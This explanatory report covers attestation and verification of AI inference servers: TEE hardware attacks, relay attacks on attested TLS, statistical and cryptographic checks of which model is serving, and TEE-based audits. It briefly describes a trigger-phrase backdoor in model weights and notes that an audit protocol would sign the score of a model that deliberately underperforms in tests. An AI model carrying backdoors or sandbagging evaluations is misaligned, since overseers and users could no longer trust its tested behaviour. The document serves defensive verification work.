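Mior, from the same group at ETH Zurich, corrupts the table through a separate flaw. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers turned on debugging in a protected virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, and the security processor signed it. They tested one EPYC 9135 and consider the two previous generations potentially affected. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, calls it a software-only attack, although it needs a device such as a graphics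 card, which AI servers already have.

In Skyfall, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine without altering its attestation report. They had changed the machine's kernel to pause while the key was within reach, but they say a real attacker could use a known technique to step through the virtual machine to the same point. The hospital should take this seriously because its server also holds a valuable key, the one that decrypts the model weights.

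*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) also uses an interposer, but to interfere with memory instead of watching it. The board drops chosen writes, so the old data stays in memory. That data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check that it is current. On TDX, the researchers started a virtual machine with their own software and overwrote its launch measurement with an approved one. Intel's trusted module then issued a valid report for that machine.

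The parts for one system cost $159, excluding labor and development. Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the attacker does everything after that in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory, which an alert operator might have noticed, but this one runs at full speed.

### Why a stolen processor key undermines the GPU's report

None of these attacks steals a GPU's key, but Chuang and colleagues still passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI work without TEE protection. They did this by presenting a GPU report from a different computer.

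They could do this because only the processor's report identifies the software that controls the GPU. The shared nonce described earlier doesn't prevent this, because someone with a stolen processor key can write any nonce into the processor's report, forward the matching GPU nonce to a genuine H100 elsewhere, and get back a genuine report.

Suppose an operator did this with the hospital's model. The key broker would receive a TDX report listing the approved loader, along with reports from eight GPUs in confidential mode. It would encrypt the weight key with the public key in the forged TDX report, and the operator would decrypt the weight key on an ordinary computer. Checking the GPUs more strictly wouldn't help, because their reports would be accurate.

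### A true report from somebody else's server

A relay attack works without a forged report. Understanding it requires knowing how the hospital's client sets up an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value calculated from it. Each then combines its own secret with the value it received, and both get the same result, which an eavesdropper can't work out.

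In a toy version, each side raises 5 to the power of its secret number, divides by 23 and sends the remainder. The hospital picks 3 and sends 10, while the server picks 4 and sends 4. The hospital then calculates 4³ and the server 10⁴, and both get a remainder of 18 when they divide by 23. They use this shared secret to derive the connection's encryption keys.

The server also signs the exchange with a private key. Attestation can tie this key to the hardware in the same way as a receipt-signing key. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain that their system, Cocos AI, fills the report's data field with:

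report data = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

The client recalculates the hash from the public key it was offered and the nonce it sent. A match shows that the attested software generated this key and that the report is fresh.

Now suppose an attacker has copied the server's private key and controls the network between the server and the hospital. The hospital sends its nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the real server, which returns a true report. The attacker passes the report on but takes the server's place in the key exchange, picking 7 and sending 17. The hospital and the attacker now share the secret 14. The nonce, the public key and the measurements all match, so the hospital sends the patient records to the attacker.

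Nothing in the report depends on the shared secret. If the real server had tied the report to its result, 18, the hospital would have noticed that its own result was different, 14.

### Seven ways to bind a report to a connection

The draft framework MITRE published relies on this kind of binding. In the example given earlier, Spina and colleagues calculate the nonces from a random challenge and a hash of the connection's public key, the same two inputs that Cocos AI uses.

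In 2026, a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven methods and found that none prevents relaying. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) and a longer Internet-Draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), list what each method puts in the report.

| Method | Report contains | Used by |
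|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed |
| 3 | An "early exporter", a value derived from the client's opening message | None listed |
| 4 | The server's public key | None listed |
| 5 | The attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| 6 | The attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype |
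| 7 | The attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An Internet-Draft on TLS attestation |

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They modeled TLS 1.3 with the server sending its report during the handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection. They asked whether a client that accepts a report must share the same secret with the attested server.

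Binding has three levels. Level 1 ties the report to the shared secret (the 18 in the toy example), level 2 to a key that protects part of the handshake, and level 3 to the key that protects the patient records. Each level implies the ones below it. All seven methods allowed relaying, and the group doubts that any report sent during the handshake can reach level 3 on its own.

The model doesn't cover how easily someone could get the private key, which is usually the main practical question. Against method 1, the attacker forwards the nonce and doesn't need a stolen key, but the group's attack on method 4 requires one. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the same requirement for Cocos AI, where the attacker must first extract the key, for instance through physical access or a side channel.

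The condition is hard to meet, but TEE.fail shows that it can be met. Chuang and colleagues extracted private keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. The MITRE framework's binding therefore helps against replayed and mismatched reports, but it adds no protection once the connection's key leaks. Repeating the checks every 60 seconds wouldn't expose the relay either, because the real server would keep passing and the attacker could keep forwarding its reports.

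### How the projects replied

In most of the replies that Sardar and colleagues list, the respondents conceded the point. Maintainers declared the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype vulnerable on July 17, 2026, and archived it five days later. The Internet-Draft was withdrawn on July 23. Edgeless Systems published a security advisory on July 29 with a severity of 7.4 out of 10, and Privasys published five advisories in September.

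Cocos AI gave the longest reply. Miladinovic and colleagues accepted that their protocol's security depended entirely on one key staying secret, but pointed out that an attacker must break the TEE's isolation to get it. Cocos AI announced in a later post, *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, that version 0.9.0 reaches level 2. Miladinovic and colleagues also note that the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without using formal methods and had not found the relay attack.

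*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by the confidential computing company Anjuna, argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction and left the hardware and remote attestation intact. This is correct, but a hospital that buys a finished service gets the protocol construction along with the hardware, so it needs to know which construction its supplier uses.

Sardar and colleagues favor attestation after the handshake, when both sides already have the keys that will protect the data. The client has to hold back its records until it has checked the report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes how to add this pause without changing the server's application. Its system, TLSLatch, checks that the value the server sent for this key exchange came from inside the protected machine, and blocks outgoing traffic until the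 check succeeds. In the toy example, the check would have failed on the attacker's 17.

### "Outside the threat model"

AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel takes the same position on physical interposers. Both companies gave a similar answer in September, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

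The argument is somewhat persuasive for a server in a large cloud company's data center. The Ritual author describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical control at Google's data centers. An attacker would have to get the interposer past these controls, fit it to a working server and rely on everyone who knew to keep quiet. A software attack has fewer witnesses and can reach many machines, so ruling it out is useful even if the physical attack remains possible.

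But the guards work for the operator, and the hospital wanted attestation so that it wouldn't have to take the operator's word. Under the vendors' exclusion, it still has to do so for the security of the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues also make this objection, noting that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They add that an attacker could get in even if the company is honest, for example through a contractor with access to the racks, a memory module altered during shipping, or a government order.

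Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before leaving for Apple in 2025, was blunter. In remarks the Ritual author quotes, Glaze called the idea of removing the host from the circle of trust "a bad one" and described confidential computing as a way to make compelled disclosure of customer data too expensive. On this view, the hospital would still trust its cloud company, but confidential computing would make it expensive for the company to betray that trust.

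The argument is weakest when the operator is the party under examination. Suppose a regulator wants proof that a model's owner is running version 3 on its own servers. The owner has physical access to the machines, plenty of time and possibly a strong motive, and can easily afford a $159 board. A TDX report from those servers would help rule out an administrator's mistake or an outside hacker's tampering, but it would guard against forgery by the owner only to the extent that the regulator independently controls the hardware.

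Networks that let strangers contribute machines have the same problem. The WireTap paper recommends that these networks stop treating a valid report as enough for admission and require further permission as well.

### What can the hospital require?

The usual defenses cover different failures, so a policy that includes only one of them leaves large gaps.

| What goes wrong | Minimum firmware version | List of approved machines | Guarded building |
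|---|---|---|---|
| A key stolen from an Intel server elsewhere signs a false report | No help | Rejects the report | No help |
| Someone fits an interposer to the hospital's server | No help | No help | Helps, unless the operator is the attacker |
| The operator uses Fabricked or Mior on the hospital's server | Helps once a fix exists | No help | No help |
| Someone with a stolen connection key relays a true report | Helps if an update closes the leak | No help | Helps if the theft needs physical access |

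Requiring a minimum firmware version protects against flaws like Fabricked because the genuine security processor still signs the report and includes its own version. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the values to require for a flaw of this type, such as an SEV-SNP firmware version of at least 29 for the EPYC 7003 series. However, someone with the secret extracted from a chip in that series (the Milan generation) could sign a report that lists version 29 whatever firmware the chip was running.

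A minimum also protects only against flaws that someone has already found and fixed. The ETH Zurich group has published other attacks on AMD's design this year. In one, *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) gained read and write access inside a fully attested virtual machine. The hospital should expect to raise its minimum regularly, and to have no defense against each new flaw in the weeks before the fix arrives.

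A list of approved machines limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Every Intel report identifies the processor it came from, and a stolen key can sign only for the chip it belongs to. If the hospital accepts only the processor in its own server, it will reject reports signed with a key from a thief's home laboratory. Someone the hospital trusts has to compile the list and check the machines, and the entry must change whenever the operator replaces a processor. Apple's ledger of every Google Cloud machine in its service works the same way.

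Operators could help by signing a statement that they control a particular machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a TDX report from Google Cloud carried no such signature when the essay appeared. Its author could run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and get a report that looked the same. Intel had designed a format for these statements, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, but had not released the tools for it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) and *TEE Anchor* take related approaches that link a machine to a data center or to an organization that vouches for it.

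The lasting fix is better memory protection. Intel's older SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, so the same value looked different each time it was written. But it covered at most 512 megabytes, and servers needed about a terabyte. Intel gave up the stronger protection to cover that much memory, and has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in current chips.

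The hospital could ask for TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks. In the default mode, DDRop gave the researchers a 50% chance per attempt of switching someone else's virtual machine into debug mode. The stronger mode blocks this tampering with other customers' machines, but it doesn't stop an attacker from forging the measurement of their own machine, because the old data there is encrypted under the right key. Preventing that requires a check that memory is current, which the hospital would have to wait for new processors to get.

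### Signatures that age

The signatures may also weaken. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Intel's attestation key is an ECDSA key, which depends on elliptic curves. The private key is a large number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve. Everyone can know Q and G, and the system is secure as long as nobody can compute d from them.

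A large enough quantum computer could compute d from Q using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published standards for signatures designed to resist attacks by such a computer.

If someone did learn to calculate d from Q, they could forge reports for a chip without touching it, because its public key is in its certificate. They could choose a processor on the hospital's approved list and claim that it runs the newest firmware, and no defense in the table above would detect the forgery.

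The hospital can update its client software to use new cryptography in an afternoon, but the keys and secrets that manufacturers put into chips stay there for the life of the server. A firmware update might be able to derive a new type of key from an existing secret, but the chip maker would also have to issue new certificates, and every verifier would have to accept them. A hospital buying or renting servers for several years should ask whether the manufacturer has a plan for these changes.

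Old reports would lose value as well. If ECDSA failed in 2030, an auditor with a 2026 report could no longer tell whether the hardware had signed it in 2026 or a forger had signed it later. A transparency log would help, because its tree depends on hashes instead of elliptic curves. But the log's own signature might be suspect too, so the auditor would need a copy of the root that an independent party had saved before 2030.

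## Can the model be checked without trusting the hardware?

An operator with a stolen signing key can send the hospital a valid-looking attestation report while a cheaper model answers the doctors' questions. The hospital can still check for the substitution using methods that don't rely on a key inside a chip. It can test the text statistically, have someone recompute part of the work on another machine, or ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the model's weights, that a stated calculation produced the answer.

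### How many answers to check

Suppose the operator sends a fraction p of requests to another model, and the hospital picks n answers at random and checks them perfectly. Each answer is genuine with probability 1 − p, so all n are genuine with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one substitute is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of answers from another model | Substitutes per day at 2 requests per second | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
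|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17,280 | 29 |
| 5% | 8,640 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,728 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 173 | 2,995 |

The formula fails if the operator can tell which answers the hospital will check. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires test questions that look like ordinary traffic. The hospital could mix in questions about invented patients, or wait until answers about real patients arrive before choosing which to check.

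Real checks also make mistakes. A check that catches only half of the substitutes has the same effect as halving p. If a check wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, 59 checks will raise at least one false alarm 45% of the time.

### Testing the text

Most commercial interfaces return only text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, test it by running the claimed model on their own computer and measuring how surprising each answer is to that model. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability: 0.69 for a token with a 50% chance, 4.6 for one with a 1% chance. Each answer gets the score:

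z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √Σ(variance of surprisal)

An answer from the claimed model should usually score near zero, while another model's answer may contain tokens that push the score up. An honest provider's settings, such as a different sampling temperature, also change the scores. The test therefore finds the temperature that best centers the batch's scores on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from running the same procedure on the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

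The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services. In simulations where providers replaced 10% of answers, the test used 200 requests and caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A perfect check of each answer would have caught them almost every time. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

The test was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one setting, it detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. It also rarely flagged services that used four-bit weights when the answers were short. But it flagged a service that openly added its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, so an alarm doesn't show that the weights have changed, for the reason Camargo gives.

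The checker needs the claimed model's weights, which the hospital doesn't have. The owner could run the test to catch a dishonest operator, but to catch a dishonest owner, the hospital would need an independent auditor with a copy of the weights. The hospital could instead compare new answers with those the doctors saved during their month of testing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, model equality testing, that needs only two such sets of answers. But when Mei and colleagues adapted it to their short-answer setting, it never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests.

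### Why two GPUs disagree

Two machines running the same model correctly often give different answers to the same request, so an auditor with the weights can't rely on repeating a request and comparing the answers. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums into pieces, and different types of GPU split them differently, so their results can differ.

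Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three language models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, always choosing the highest-scoring token. The text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test. Once one token differs, every later token may differ too.

A token changes when rounding shifts the gap between the two highest scores by more than the size of that gap. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the typical shift was 0.063, and about 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1. For small gaps, ten times more precision gives roughly ten times fewer changed tokens, so raising precision removes them all only if the arithmetic becomes exact. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of the additions in the model's largest calculations. Only one problem in one of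 their 12 test combinations then differed between GPUs. Their method can't use tensor cores, the GPU's fastest arithmetic units.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of a provider's GPU exactly on an ordinary processor, without requiring changes to the GPU. This would suit an auditor who checks a few answers, although Cooper and colleagues put the slowdown at about tenfold.

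### Recomputing with a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues accept the rounding differences and measure them. In their first method, Token-DiFR, the server and the checker share a random seed. The server uses the seed to generate a noise value for every possible token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The checker runs the question and answer through the approved model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer, and adds the same noise to the scores.

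| Next token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total | Gap if the server returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.05 |
| Drug B | 1.30 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Drug C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.75 |

In this invented example, an honest server should return drug B. Rounding could explain an answer of drug A, but probably not drug C. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish four-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly.

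To choose a tolerance, the auditor runs the approved model on every type of GPU and software setup the hospital would accept, averages the gaps over batches of, say, 1,000 tokens, and sets a limit that only 1% of honest batches exceed. The auditor then tests the limit on deliberately altered setups to find out which changes it misses.

Accepting more setups raises the limit and makes small changes harder to detect. With one model, allowing two GPU types made it hard to tell a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. The researchers left another software package out of the honest set because it produced gaps about as large as those from a change they wanted to catch. Someone at the hospital would also have to judge which setups to accept.

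*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) shows that some errors are too small for any workable tolerance to catch. Chen planted five kinds of fault in the last step of an eight-bit calculation. None moved a result by more than one rounding step, and a tolerance has to allow at least that much for legitimate differences. Restricting the model's scaling factors to powers of two made two different programs agree exactly, so a checker can require identical results. Errors this small matter to engineers comparing GPU programs, but a hospital checking whether it has been given a cheaper model can probably ignore them.

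Rare changes are a bigger concern for the hospital. The earlier rule that added 1.39 to drug B's score would create a gap of up to 1.39 whenever it changed the choice. If it did so once in 10,000 tokens, the average gap would barely change. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several detectors side by side, including some that give more weight to rare large gaps.

The server can also send a fingerprint of its activations, the internal values that the model calculates for each token. *TOPLOC* (2025) reported detecting every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization because it uses a single threshold for all models. Their version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by multiplying them by a shared random matrix, and the checker measures the distance between the server's result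 and its own. It detected four-bit weights from two tokens.

A fingerprint shows that the approved model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write any answer, run it through the approved model and send a valid fingerprint. This would defeat the purpose of using a cheaper model to save money, since the provider must still run the approved one, but it would work for a provider that wanted to promote a favored drug. The shared seed in Token-DiFR makes this much harder. The seed must apply to ordinary requests, because if checks covered only requests at temperature zero, where no seed is needed, a provider could answer just those requests honestly.

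Anyone who recomputes an answer to check it must see the question, so if the owner does the checking, the hospital should send the owner only questions about invented patients.

### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify a model's answer without seeing the weights. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the owner to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the owner's software writes the model's arithmetic as equations and produces a proof that they all hold.

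Much of a language model's computation consists of long sums, and many of these systems prove the results with a method called sumcheck. For example, 1 + 2x + y has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 when x and y are each 0 or 1, and the prover claims that these values add up to 10.

1. The prover adds up the values over y and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 + 7 = 10, and picks a random x, say 5. The line gives 23.
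2. The prover sends the formula at x = 5, which is 11 + y. The checker gets 11 + 12 = 23 and picks y = 7, which gives 18.
3. The checker confirms against the commitment that the formula equals 18 at x = 5 and y = 7.

A prover who claimed 11 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random choice among trillions of numbers would almost certainly expose the lie. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

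The prover's work is much heavier. A proof has to account for every intermediate value, using whole-number arithmetic that AI chips weren't built for (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). Even so, proving has become much faster. Two systems appeared in November, one described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and the other in Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

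| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (2026) | Sable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 13 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| GPU | One A100 | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Tokens proved per second | 2.6 | About 110 | 44 |
| Proof size | Under 0.2 MB for 2,048 tokens | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

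According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model that FlashProve uses. FlashProve proves tokens more than 5,000 times faster, but it still needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software does to process the same text. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor.

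The hospital could request proofs for a random sample of answers and wouldn't need one for every answer. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could produce proofs for 59 answers in about nine minutes, with 1,024 tokens per request. A dense 70-billion-parameter model would take longer because it uses about four times as many parameters per token, and FlashProve doesn't yet support dense models.

Both 2026 systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, which rounds in a fixed way. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. Solberg's integer model chose the same top token as the 16-bit original 86.3% of the time. The owner would therefore have to serve the integer version, and the doctors would have to test it.

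Proofs also differ in how much of the answer they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, and Solberg notes that it doesn't cover random sampling and would still pass if someone had cut the answer short. Its limit of 1,024 tokens is too low for most patient records. Sable covers the whole answer, including sampling, and handles 16,384 tokens. But its proofs leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a private model's weights. At two requests per second, that would take less than three hours.

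*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise that takes less computation. The server commits to all its intermediate values and reveals only a sample of them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model that zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove. However, the checker receives some of the actual weights and can miss an error outside the sample.

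*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that when the weights are private, an owner can hide a small model inside a large one by adding layers that pass their input through unchanged. The owner can then run the small model, charge for the large one and still produce valid proofs. If the doctors tested the model under the same commitment, the error rate they measured still applies, and the hospital has only overpaid. If they relied on the advertised size instead, the proof gives them no assurance.

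### Recognizing a GPU by its timing

Many rented GPUs have no attestation that a customer can use. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes identifying them by timing their memory reads. A small program that needs no administrator rights measures how many clock cycles each processing unit takes to read from different parts of memory. The resulting map reflects the chip's physical layout.

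On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the measurements typically varied by only 0.09 cycles. A classifier assigned all 358 processing units from that GPU and an RTX PRO 6000 to the correct chip. Because these are different models, the experiment doesn't show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim.

The maps also differed between GPU generations. A B200 consists of two joined chips, and reading across the join took 30 extra cycles. To check the machine's location, the researchers timed signals from 169 internet measurement points. A signal can't travel faster than light does in fiber, so a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds puts the machine within 79 kilometers of the measurement point. After discarding one faulty reading, they placed the B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out 11 other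 locations.

The method does not identify which model is running, and Alpay and Alpay recommend it only for cooperative hosts. An operator with full control of the machine could refuse to run the program and might be able to replay a saved map.

### Which decisions can do without a hardware report?

| Decision | Can another method replace the hardware report? | What could corroborate the report? |
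|---|---|---|
| Release the weight key | No | Timing, for the GPU's type and location |
| Send patient records | No | Recomputed answers about invented patients |
| Rely on one answer | Yes: a proof of the whole reply from the version the doctors tested | An activation fingerprint |
| Keep using the service next month | Yes, if the question is which model has been answering: recomputation by an auditor with the weights and seeds | A statistical test of the text |

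The key broker has to decide before the model has answered anything, so it can't test the answers first. The hospital can test the service before sending real records, but even a perfect proof that version 3 wrote a summary doesn't show that the server kept no copy of the patient's record. Both therefore still need the hardware report to make their decisions, despite the forgeries.

A proof is most useful to a regulator examining a model owner that runs its own servers. With physical access, the owner might forge a hardware report, but it couldn't produce a valid proof for weights other than those it committed to. The regulator would still learn only about the requests that came with proofs, and the owner could be running anything on its other machines.

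## Can attestation tie a deployed model to its safety evaluation or licence?

The hospital's doctors spent a month testing version 3 on old cases and accepted its error rate. That result is a good guide to how the model will handle new patients only if four premises hold:

1. The test covered a particular model, M, under a particular configuration, C.
2. The test was sound, so its result fairly describes how M behaves under C.
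3. The server is now running M under C.
4. The new setting resembles the one in the test.

Attestation can support the first and third premises, because both concern what a computer ran. It can't show that the doctors chose good cases and marked the summaries correctly, or that next year's patients will resemble last year's.

Someone also has to collect the evidence during the test. If the doctors saved the server's reports that month, the hospital can compare the hashes in them with today's. Without those saved reports, the hospital can use today's report to identify the model running now, but not the one the doctors tested.

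### A backdoor, a prompt and a dose database

Suppose someone trained version 3 to recommend drug A whenever a record contains a certain rare phrase. If the phrase appears in one record in a million, the chance that it came up in 1,000 test cases is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%

The backdoor is in the weights the doctors tested, so the weight hash doesn't change after the test and every check passes. Attestation becomes useful once someone finds the backdoor, because the hospital can then work out which servers loaded those weights.

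A new system prompt is easier to detect. If the owner adds "keep summaries under 50 words" after the test and the measured software hashes the prompt, the report changes and the hospital's client refuses the server. The client would also refuse if the owner only corrected a spelling mistake, so someone has to decide which changes require another test.

Tools are harder to cover. If version 3 looks up doses in another company's database, a hash of the tool list will reveal an added tool, but not a change to the data in that database. The database company could switch from milligrams to micrograms without changing anything on the hospital's server.

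| What happens | Premise that fails | Does the server's report reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 had a backdoor before the test | The test was sound | No |
| Someone adds a backdoor after the test | The server runs M | Yes, if the evidence covers the weights |
| The owner edits the system prompt | The server runs M under C | Yes, if the evidence covers the prompt |
| The dose database changes its units | The setting resembles the tested one | No |
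| The hospital starts using the model for children | The setting resembles the tested one | No |

### Running the audit inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits* describes how to collect evidence during a test when the model's owner won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the questions. In each of the protocol's three stages, a TEE attests to its software and public key before anyone sends it a secret.

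1. **Prepare (optional).** The owner sends the encrypted model to the TEE, which quantizes it and hashes both versions. The TEE publishes an attestation linking the two hashes in a transparency log and returns the smaller model to the owner in encrypted form.
2. **Audit.** The owner uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. It then publishes one overall score, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
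3. **Inference.** Another TEE downloads these attestations and includes them in its own. It shuts down if the owner loads a model with a different hash. When a user sends an encrypted question, the TEE returns the answer with an attestation that links the model, its audit score, the question and the answer.

The hospital could then check that each summary came from the audited model. The paper also suggests that after a crash, the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to show that the model driving the car had passed an audit.

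Keeping the test questions secret helps make the test valid, because the owner can't train the model on them. But the hospital can't see the questions either, so it gets a hash of the test and has to trust the auditor and the regulator who agreed on the contents. The paper lists models that deliberately underperform in tests as a problem with current audits, but its protocol would sign such a model's score like any other.

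The pseudocode for the audit stage also needs to include the score in the signing step. It passes the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, so the same attestation would fit any result.

The prototype ran a four-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, in an AWS Nitro enclave. It answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (news articles to summarize) and ToxicChat (user messages that may provoke toxic replies). The GPU used for comparison ran the 16-bit version.

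| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | NVIDIA L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summaries (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

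The prototype costs $5.80 to run in the enclave, 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for the ordinary four-core machine. At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave would take nearly three hours to write 500 summaries of 38 tokens, the median length, compared with about a minute and a half on the GPU. Copying the model into the enclave takes up to two more minutes.

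Most of this overhead arises because Nitro enclaves can't use GPUs. The paper's projected overhead for a version on protected GPUs was as low as fivefold. That now looks too high, since well-tuned software on NVIDIA's newer GPUs loses only a few percent of its speed in confidential mode.

The protocol lets an owner audit the four-bit model and deploy the full one. In the prototype, the full model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU, although a difference in context length may explain part of the gap. The hospital can't count on the deployed model being better than the audited one, so it should ask for an audit of the version that will answer its questions.

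A genuine score can also be imprecise. The enclave's toxicity rate is based on 12 toxic answers out of 500, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%. An owner could benefit from this uncertainty by repeating the audit and publishing only the best run, so the log should record every audit that starts.

### From the training data to the answer

Chantasantitam and colleagues apply the same idea to more of a model's history. Their framework, PAL\*M, attests properties, which are statements about how a computation's outputs relate to its inputs. For an evaluation, the property is that a certain score came from running a certain test on a certain model. The evidence consists of:

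H(model), H(tokenizer), H(test data), H(score), GPU report

H is a hash. The measured software adds the name of the operation and a challenge from the requester, then gets a TDX quote that covers them all. The requester can pass the quote to any number of regulators or customers, who can check it without contacting the machine.

Similar evidence covers data preparation, training, fine-tuning and inference, so several quotes can form a chain. The first might show that the owner fine-tuned a base model on a specific set of medical records and obtained a model with hash X. A second might show how X scored on the auditor's test, and a third might show that X produced Tuesday's summary. The hospital can check this chain without seeing the records or the weights.

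As with the evidence for a single answer, the sampling settings have no separate hash. Neither does the system prompt, so the measured software has to fix both.

The prototype combined Intel TDX with one H100. These times compare the same machine with and without PAL\*M, so they exclude the cost of TDX itself:

| Task | Without attestation of the property | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B, test data in memory | 7.73 minutes | 7.93 minutes | 2.6% |
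| The same, test data on disk | 7.80 minutes | 8.78 minutes | 12.6% |
| German–English translation test on the same model, data in memory | 121.23 minutes | 121.71 minutes | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning the same model, data on disk | 258.07 minutes | 261.74 minutes | 1.4% |
| Quantizing the same model | 12.90 minutes | 13.55 minutes | 5.1% |
| Calculating statistics on a book collection, data on disk | 331.73 minutes | 576.97 minutes | 73.9% |

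Hashing data on disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the task, so it matters most when the task itself is quick.

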